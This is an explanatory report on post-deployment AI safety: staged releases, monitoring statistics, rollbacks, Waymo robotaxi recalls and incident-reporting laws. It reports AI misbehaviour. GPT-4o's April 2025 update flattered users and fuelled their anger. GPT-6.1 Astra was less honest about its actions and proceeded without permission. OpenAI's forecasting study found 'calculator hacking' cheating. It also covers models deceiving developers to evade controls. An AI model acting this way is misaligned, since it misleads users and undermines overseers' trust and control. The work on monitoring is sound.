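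Published evidence of a serious weakness in the sepsis model, together with a better replacement from the same supplier, was not enough to make every buyer switch. In August 2025, four years after the critical study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version, according to Wong and colleagues. Another 95, with 731 hospitals between them, had the new one. Some of those that kept the original may have adjusted it or found that it worked well enough locally. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* says that outside studies of the original reported AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

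Companies could provide better evidence by publishing their risk limits before an assessment begins and reporting each time a result led them to delay, change or cancel a release.

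## Staged release, monitoring and rollback

A company that releases an AI system can limit how many people the system's mistakes affect. In a *staged release*, it gives a new version to a small group first and widens access as evidence comes in. If the evidence shows problems, it can return everyone to an earlier version, which is called a *rollback*. The company usually makes that decision itself, whereas regulators order or oversee many product recalls.

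Engineers often begin with a *shadow deployment*, in which the new version answers real questions but users see only the old version's answers. This can reveal bad answers without hurting anyone, but it can't show how people would respond to them. In a *canary release*, a small share of users gets the new version. An *A/B test* splits users between two versions and compares the results. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) explains that companies release models this way because offline tests, which run on stored examples, can't fully predict how a model will behave in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends starting with shadow mode and moving to full release only after testing both the monitoring and the rollback.

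### Stages and stopping rules

Suppose a company whose assistant answers a billion questions a day plans to release an update like this:

| Stage | Share of questions | Minimum wait | Questions answered | Expected dangerous answers at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3 days | 3 million | 3 |
| 2 | 1% | 7 days | 70 million | 70 |
| 3 | 10% | 7 days | 700 million | 700 |
| Full release | 100% | – | 1 billion a day | 1,000 a day |

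If failures are independent, the rule of three implies about a 95% chance of at least one failure in the first stage. But the questions in this stage come from real users, so any harm is real.

The 95% is the chance that a failure occurs, but someone must also recognise it. A person wrongly told that two medicines are safe together has no reason to complain until they fall ill, and may not blame the assistant even then. If people recognise only one dangerous answer in 100, the company's chance of learning about any during the first stage drops to 3%. Raising it back to 95% would take 300 million questions.

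Each stage also has to last long enough for harm to appear. If a bad combination of medicines takes two weeks to make someone ill, a three-day stage will end before the first patient sees a doctor. The harms that appear also depend on who gets access first. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI initially limited the model to businesses so that they could fix security weaknesses. That gives defenders a head start, but it reveals little about how the model would respond to a distressed teenager.

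A *stopping rule* specifies in advance what evidence will halt the release. Suppose the old version gives one dangerous answer per million, and the company decides to stop if reviewers confirm seven or more in a first stage of three million answers. If reviewers find every dangerous answer, an update as safe as the old version would trigger the rule by chance about 3% of the time, and one three times as dangerous would trigger it about 79% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more bad updates but also stop more good ones. The company should choose the threshold before launch, because afterwards it could dismiss seven cases as bad luck.

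Someone must also have the authority to halt the release. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends naming that authority and recording the versions, the exposure, any alerts and the reason for a rollback. It also recommends preventing the system from changing itself during the trial, since the company would then be watching a different system from the one it tested. Even if the system stays fixed, users' questions can change from week to week. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that there has been little formal study of staged model releases under such conditions. Running the old and new versions on the same days helps, because any change in the questions affects both.

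### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, did well in a trial with real users but made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning more likely to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts or fuelling their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such updates partly by scoring the model's answers with several *reward signals* and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

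The offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in its release process measured it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the offline and A/B results instead.

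Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that users in an A/B test were more likely to return to one version of ChatGPT every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found that version too eager to keep conversations going.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem quickly but could not undo the training. On Monday it began a full rollback, which it spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

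The trial failed because of what OpenAI measured. Users in the A/B test must have received many flattering answers, but they liked those answers. Claude's users similarly gave more thumbs up to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. A larger or longer trial with the same measures would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, think OpenAI was lucky that examples of this fault spread so widely on social media. The fault seemed to affect everyone, and the examples were often funny or alarming. Around the same time, Reddit users described relatives who had developed delusions while talking to ChatGPT. Many of those cases had gone on for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them. These reports led to no comparable response from OpenAI.

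The rollback also restored a version that was too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to its late-March update to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the late-March update was one of them. Altman had already received emails in March from users who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. But OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

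### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add an opt-in "alpha" phase before some launches, improve its offline and A/B tests, and check more carefully whether models followed its published principles. It said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

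The clearest evidence of change is in testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) included sycophancy scores. On an offline test, where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so some of the improvement could come from the model learning to produce answers that score well. When OpenAI updated the default model in October 2025, it published safety results comparing the update with the August version, which is consistent with its promise to say more about updates.

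In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, describes the decision as a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, agrees with Zeff that OpenAI would not release the model. Either way, a behaviour problem blocked a launch, as OpenAI had promised. However, this model did badly on formal tests, so the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a model did well on them and only the testers were worried, as in April 2025. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the alpha phase has become routine.

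### What companies monitor

*Monitoring* means collecting and analysing evidence about a system while people use it. Companies can combine several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated classifiers | Known problems, across huge numbers of conversations | Problems that nobody built them to find |
| Samples read by people | Subtle or unfamiliar problems | Rare problems |
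| User reports | Failures that annoy or frighten people | Failures that people like or don't notice |
| Outcome data, such as hospital records | Actual harm | Harm that nobody connects to the system |

User reports depend heavily on who sends them. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) examined clinicians' feedback on software that drafts medical notes. Much of the feedback had nothing to do with safety, and the researchers expect some doctors to be more willing than others to report problems. A ward with no reports may still have errors that a doctor corrects without telling anyone.

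All of these counts need to be compared with a baseline, or normal level, and adjusted for exposure. If reports of harm double while use triples, the failure rate has probably fallen by a third, but twice as many people may be getting hurt. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares harm between two periods in this way, and warns that a harm it classes as "receding" may still be a heavy burden. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adds that accurate monitoring depends on better reporting of exposure, which outsiders often can't measure.

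The previous version is a convenient baseline for each update, but using it alone can hide a gradual decline. If each of 20 updates raised the failure rate by 10%, no single comparison would look alarming, but the final rate would be almost seven times the original. Also comparing each update with a fixed older version would reveal the trend.

A company can also forecast a new model's behaviour and check the forecast after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Automated graders then estimated how common 20 kinds of misbehaviour would be. After release, the same graders measured how common they were in the new model's real conversations.

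When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst forecast was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted (35.2 cases per 100,000 instead of 1.7). Williams and colleagues set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000, which is about 30 times the rate of a one-in-a-million fault.

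### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous. A detector is 99% *sensitive*, so it flags 99% of dangerous conversations, and 99% *specific*, so it correctly ignores 99% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would produce these results:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

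Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real. The detector is good, but harmless conversations are so common that its 1% error rate produces about a hundred false alarms for every real one. At a billion conversations a day, it would raise about 10 million alarms. If each took a minute to check, the company would need about 21,000 people working eight-hour days. The same problem affects OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in distress.

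The false alarms can also hide a sudden deterioration. If an update doubled the number of dangerous conversations to 200 per million, alarms would rise from 10,098 to 10,196, a 1% increase that could easily pass for ordinary variation.

A second, more careful check of the flagged conversations helps a great deal. If it catches 90% of the dangerous ones and clears 99% of the harmless ones, about 89 real alarms and 100 false ones remain per million conversations, so nearly half are real. If dangerous conversations doubled, the remaining alarms would rise by 47%, which is much easier to notice. But if both checks use similar models and the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 false alarms remain, and fewer than 2% of all alarms are real.

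Even with a good second check, a billion conversations a day would leave about 189,000 alarms. Reviewers could estimate how many are real by reading a random sample of 1,000. If 470 of those were real, they could estimate the daily number of real alarms at between 83,000 and 95,000. That is accurate enough for deciding on a rollback, but it doesn't help the users whose conversations nobody read. To help users in danger, the company has to respond to every alarm, perhaps by showing a helpline number, which does little harm if the alarm is false.

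Reviewers should also read conversations that raised no alarm. In this example, the two checks together miss about 11 dangerous conversations per million, so 1,000 random ones would almost certainly contain none of them. Reviewers would need to read about 275,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. They can improve their chances by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the alarm threshold, as long as they correct for this uneven sampling when they estimate the overall rate.

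### Finding patterns in reports

People's reports can also trigger a statistical alarm. Suppose a company normally receives 20 reports of dangerous medical advice a week. By chance alone, it would receive 35 or more in only about one week in 700, but a company that tracked 1,000 kinds of harm this way would get one or two such false alarms every week. Checking the totals every day would add more.

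Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, designed a method that allows for both many comparisons and constant checking. It looks for groups of people who appear among the reports more often than their share of users would suggest. For each group, it tests whether

share of reports from the group > β × the group's share of users

Here β (beta) is the threshold at which a group's over-representation causes concern. It should be above 1, because some groups may complain more. If a group reaches this threshold and is at most b times as likely as average to report a given amount of harm, its true risk is at least β/b times the average. For example, if b is 1.25 and the group is over-represented by a factor of 1.75, its members are at least 40% more likely than average to be harmed.

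One version of the test works like a series of bets. Each group has an imaginary account that starts at 1, and every new report multiplies the balance by

1 + λ(x − βμ)

In this formula, x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and μ is the group's share of users. The algorithm adjusts the size of the bet, λ (lambda), between 0 and 1 as it goes. Suppose the group makes up 10% of users, β is 2 and λ stays at 1. A report from the group then multiplies the balance by 1.8, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If exactly 20% of reports come from the group, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the balance doesn't grow on average.

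Such an account has at most a one-in-290 chance of *ever* reaching 290. With 29 groups, setting the alarm at that level therefore keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm for any of them to at most 10%, however often somebody checks. If half of the reports came from one group, its account would typically reach 290 after about 31 reports.

Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the US government's database of possible vaccine side effects. With β at 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18–29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12–17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Studies that confirmed the risk to young men came later and used more data. However, the researchers selected reports that mentioned myocarditis, so someone would have had to suspect myocarditis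 first, as doctors did after seeing individual cases.

Another simulation used US mortgage data to model complaints from people who had been refused a loan. This was harder because there were 115 groups, with smaller differences between them. The harm was being refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. With β at 1.2, the betting test needed an average of 403 to 638 complaints, depending on who complained, and the first group it flagged had a true risk 65–70% above average. With β at 1.8, it needed between about 4,600 and 16,400 complaints. A faster test with weaker guarantees sometimes flagged groups with little extra risk. In one setting, where people in worse financial shape complained more, the groups it flagged first were on average only 5% more likely than average to suffer the harm.

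The method detects harm that falls unequally across groups, so it would not have caught the flattery in GPT-4o if that affected every group equally. To catch such a fault, a company also has to compare the total number of reports with the number it expects. The method requires knowing who the users are and who sent each report, and people may reasonably not want to give a chatbot company that information.

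Somebody also has to act on the pattern. In their work on aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS with a US database of complaints about financial companies. The agency that runs the database sends each complaint to the company, which must reply. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted from them. An AI company that collected reports itself could compare them with its updates and roll one back, but it could also ignore the reports. An outside body could apply public or legal pressure but would know much less about the system.

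### Harms that monitoring misses and rollback cannot undo

Privacy limits what a company can examine. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and they left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. These exclusions may well remove some medical conversations, such as an embarrassing question asked in a temporary chat or a question with a photo of a prescription attached. Collecting more data also creates a risk, because the logs can leak. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends removing sensitive details from logs and restricting who can read them.

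Much of the harm also happens outside the product. A patient who took the wrong medicines goes to a hospital, where staff may not ask about chatbots. National statistics are unlikely to reveal the connection either. If 100,000 people a year go to hospital after bad reactions to medicines, the total varies by about 300 from one year to the next by chance, so 100 extra cases would not stand out. To find them, somebody would have to ask patients what advice they had followed or, with their permission, link their medical records to their chats.

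Some harms develop too slowly to appear in a trial of any reasonable length. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, or feeling attached to it, began to grow much faster after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Dai and colleagues say that researchers could have spotted this almost as it happened. Such posts show a change in how people talk about ChatGPT, but they can't establish how many people use it this way or whether it hurts them. Still, they would have given OpenAI a reason to start checking for harm almost a year before the April 2025 update.

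A rollback changes only what the system does next, so it can't reverse a payment that an AI agent has already made or repair a friendship that ended because of bad advice. It also removes the update's improvements, which is why OpenAI kept the flattering March version.

Once people have copied an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anybody can download, its developer can't roll it back or see the conversations people have with copies on their own computers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) therefore recommends widening access in steps before releasing the weights. A developer could first offer the model through its own website, where it can monitor use and withdraw the model if necessary. It could also run part of the model on the user's device and the rest on its own servers, but this is slow because a language model produces text piece by piece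 and the two parts would have to communicate for every piece. Each step gives the developer more evidence, but only about the model before other people modify it.

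## Recalls and restrictions on systems already in use: robotaxis in the United States

A company can restrict or repair its own system, but sometimes a regulator has to make it act, or check whether the repair worked. The best recent US example is Waymo, which now operates in 15 cities. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the company filed at least five recalls, and California barred its cars from freeways. Even so, its cars appear to crash far less often than human drivers.

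### Waymo's safety record

Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but this figure is based on only three crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% because of chance alone. Crashes with any injury were 82% less common (841 fewer), and those that injured a pedestrian were 93% less common (87 fewer). Most of the 271.3 million miles behind these figures were driven in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles.

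Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal government, including those that other drivers caused. It compares them with police records from the same cities, adjusted for the districts where its cars drive most. Because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, Waymo raises the figure for human drivers in crashes with any injury. It doesn't correct the figure for serious crashes in this way, so the 95% may be slightly too low.

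Hawkins reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates considered Waymo's data incomplete. The comparison leaves out freeways and counts only crashes, so a car that drives past a school bus while children are boarding does not affect the figures unless it hits something.

### What federal and state regulators can do

US vehicle makers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, does not approve cars before they go on sale and acts mainly on what happens afterwards. Companies that run automated cars must report crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate possible safety defects even if there has been no crash. A company that finds a defect has to recall the vehicles,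 and NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses.

NHTSA can also demand information. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to hand over video of every known incident in which one of its cars had passed a stopped school bus, along with details of any related software change planned for the next 120 days. A company that does not answer fully and promptly risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

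States can decide whether a driverless service may use their roads, whereas NHTSA issues no operating permits. In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which also approves where it may operate and can add conditions to a permit or suspend it. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the DMV approved a larger operating area for Waymo in November 2025, and the company then asked the state's utilities commission to approve a new passenger safety plan.

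States can also regulate how a company runs its service. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that new rules require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco power cut, a dispatcher had waited far longer on Waymo's hotline.

### Cars that passed school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces its cars' failure to do so to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software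 sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a school bus and past its stop arm while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on one media report, with no reports of crashes or injuries (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025). The agency reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done this before.

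The news from Atlanta led the Austin school district in Texas to review footage from its bus cameras. The district found violations that none of its drivers had reported, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and updated the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November, lawyers for Austin ISD counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Five had occurred after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that the update was in place. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars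 would obey the law.

Four days later, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had stopped operating at those hours and whether it would file a recall. Waymo filed one on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update, so the recall changed nothing in the cars. Waymo reported 12 related citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers.

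Some cars did not receive the update until 17 November, so the five violations after 5 November don't prove that it failed. Later violations are harder to explain. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports one on 1 December, and Education Week (2026) describes another on 19 December, when a child was about to cross the street to a waiting bus.

A third incident, in Austin on 12 January 2026, involved a human operator. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes it in a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can only recommend changes. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No",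 and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. It was 7:55 a.m., within the hours when the district had wanted Waymo off the roads.

Waymo's update stopped the software from putting the bus's progress ahead of the duty to wait. It could not have prevented the January incident, because the car in that case waited until a person gave it a wrong answer. Many of the other violations may also have had causes that the recall did not cover, so they could have happened even if the update worked as designed. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but Austin had counted 19 violations by 20 November and Atlanta's schools recorded six.

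### Estimating the failure rate

The fault affected most of the fleet for about nine weeks. At NHTSA's figure of two million miles a week, that is 18 million miles, or one citation per 1.5 million miles. Waymo's own totals rose from 127 million miles at the end of September, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), to just over 220 million at the end of March. That averages 3.6 million miles a week, or one citation per 2.7 million miles. The true rate of violations was probably higher than either estimate, because many happen where nobody is filming. With only 12 citations, chance could also make either estimate wrong by nearly a factor of two.

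Miles are a poor measure of exposure here because the fault can occur only when a car meets a stopped school bus, so a failure that looks extremely rare per mile can be fairly common per encounter. NHTSA asked Waymo how often its cars met one. Suppose it was once every 10,000 miles. The cars would then have met 1,800 stopped buses in 18 million miles and failed at one in 150. At that rate, a test with 450 realistic encounters would have had a 95% chance of revealing the fault.

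Waymo's rate is not directly comparable with the one available for human drivers, because Waymo's includes only illegal passes that led to a citation, while the human rate comes from a survey that tries to count every pass. Education Week cites the survey-based estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year in the United States. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so that is about one pass every 80,000 miles, a far higher rate than Waymo's.

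Austin's cameras provide a fairer comparison because they film all drivers. School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year in the district. At 1.5 a week, Waymo's cars would account for 54 in a 36-week school year, or 0.8% of the total. This means that before the update they passed school buses illegally more often than the average driver there, unless they did at least 0.8% of the driving around Austin's school buses.

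### Checking whether a fix worked

On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished the update, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the earlier recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that most of the incidents occurred after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is hidden and reports Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March.

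The update may still have reduced the failure rate. If there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before it and 30 in the fifty weeks after, the weekly rate would have fallen by 73%, even though most of the incidents came after the update. But the later incidents show that the recall did not end the violations.

Data from Austin's cameras could have shown much sooner whether the update worked. If violations had continued at 1.5 a week, the chance of seeing none in two school weeks would have been e⁻³, or about 5%. Two weeks without a violation would therefore have been good evidence of some improvement, although showing a 90% reduction would have taken 20 such weeks. Waymo and NHTSA could have agreed on this kind of test in advance, using the district's count instead of the company's.

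NHTSA doesn't usually test a remedy when a company files a recall. Its first response may only acknowledge the filing. In the letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), for example, NHTSA asked Waymo to check that the agency had recorded the details correctly.

### Restricting one function

| Fault | Recall filed | Vehicles | Remedy when filed |
|---|---|---|---|
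| Passing stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | Software update |
| Entering flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| Entering freeway construction zones | July 2026 | 3,871 | Software update and operational changes |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving for now |
| Not staying stopped for police hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | Software update |

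Waymo reacted to the flooding fault much faster than to the school-bus fault. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the company responded the same day by restricting driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, while it worked on a permanent repair. Engineers can impose such a restriction before they understand the fault, but they have to predict where it will occur. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in four southern cities because of extreme weather and cars driving into floodwater, according to SFist (2026).

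Freeway construction zones were a harder problem. In April, six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the Bay Area. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these eleven. This was the second time that similar incidents had continued after the company updated every affected car.

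On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026)). The DMV said the cars kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrections. It also mentioned a car that had tried to pass highway patrol officers while they were slowing traffic. The ban applies to Waymo's commercial and driverless-testing permits (MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)) and lasts until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets, which California's order did not require.

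The ban stopped Waymo from driving on freeways but still allowed it on ordinary streets, where there is strong evidence that it prevents injuries. The 95% figure does not cover freeway driving. Waymo can switch off freeway driving separately, so a net benefit on ordinary streets is not a reason to allow it.

The school district's demand would have had a bigger downside, because it covered all driving for about eight hours a day. In Austin, Waymo reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.25 for human drivers. If its cars drive 100,000 miles a week there during those hours, having people drive those miles instead for four weeks would lead to about one extra injury crash, while Waymo's cars would illegally pass about six fewer school buses. Stopping might still have been right, because most injury crashes are minor and a car that hits a child beside a bus could easily kill the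 child. Keeping the cars away from streets with bus stops at those hours might have prevented most of the violations with fewer extra crashes.

### Acting before anyone is hurt

California went much further against Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, in 2023. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended the company's permits for driverless cars, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented what happened. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024.

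The DMV restricted Waymo after near misses, and the restrictions removed only part of the service's benefit. Waiting for an injury could have taken a long time. If one illegal pass in 1,000 hit a child, 1.5 passes a week in Austin would cause one such injury about every 18 school years. Restrictions made after the injury would be too late for that child, and until then the lack of injuries would look like evidence of safety. Claims Journal mentions reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold to 20,000 cars. If the number of passes grew in proportion, the average time between injuries in Austin would fall to less than four years.

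Nobody knows what share of passes would end in an injury. In its recall report, Waymo noted that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, which may make them less dangerous than a distracted human driver who does the same. But detection does not prevent every collision. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in an incident that did not involve a school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation into that collision because of a mandatory crash report (NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026)), whereas it had learned about the Atlanta school bus incident from the media.

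## Which failures get reported and investigated

A robotaxi crash is easy to report, since it happens at one moment and the company knows that its car was there. An illness caused by a chatbot's bad advice is much harder to trace. In this invented example, the medicines assistant makes 1,000 people seriously ill in a year:

| Step | Cases left | Why the others drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody falls ill | 1,000 | – |
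| A patient or doctor realises that the medicines were to blame | 300 | The illness looks like bad luck |
| Somebody connects the illness to the assistant and tells the company | 30 | Hospital staff don't ask about chatbots |
| The company judges that the case meets a legal threshold | 15 | Its lawyers doubt that the answer caused the illness |
| The company tells an authority | 12 | It fears a lawsuit |
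| The authority investigates | 3 | It has too few staff |
| Other developers learn the lesson | 1 | The findings stay confidential |

Reporting laws act mainly on the later steps. Fines heavy enough to stop companies from hiding any cases would raise the number the authority hears of from 12 to 15. It could hear of several times as many if hospitals asked patients where they got their advice.

Nobody knows the real shares. Gomez and colleagues point out that the developer can usually see the dangerous answer but not the illness, while the people who see the illness can't see the answer, which they call *detection asymmetry*. They consider this an argument for mandatory reporting, since developers also have the least incentive to report.

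### Triggers and deadlines

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and Article 3(49) defines what counts as one. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report to the EU's AI Office. California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline after discovery |
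|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach of rights |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
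| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed its safety chapter | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

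Under the AI Act's original timetable, the Article 73 reporting duty starts on 2 August 2026, though the European Commission has since proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. A provider must report once it finds a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the harm, even without proof.

SB 53 has a much higher threshold. A catastrophic risk means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Only the deception trigger requires no harm, and it applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. For stolen weights, the reporting duty mentions only death and bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues write that property damage also counts, but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower protections.

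A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so each penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller developers of models above the 10²⁶ threshold must also report, but they don't face this penalty. Reporting is voluntary for less powerful models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that open models also urgently need independent incident reporting, because researchers have shown that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

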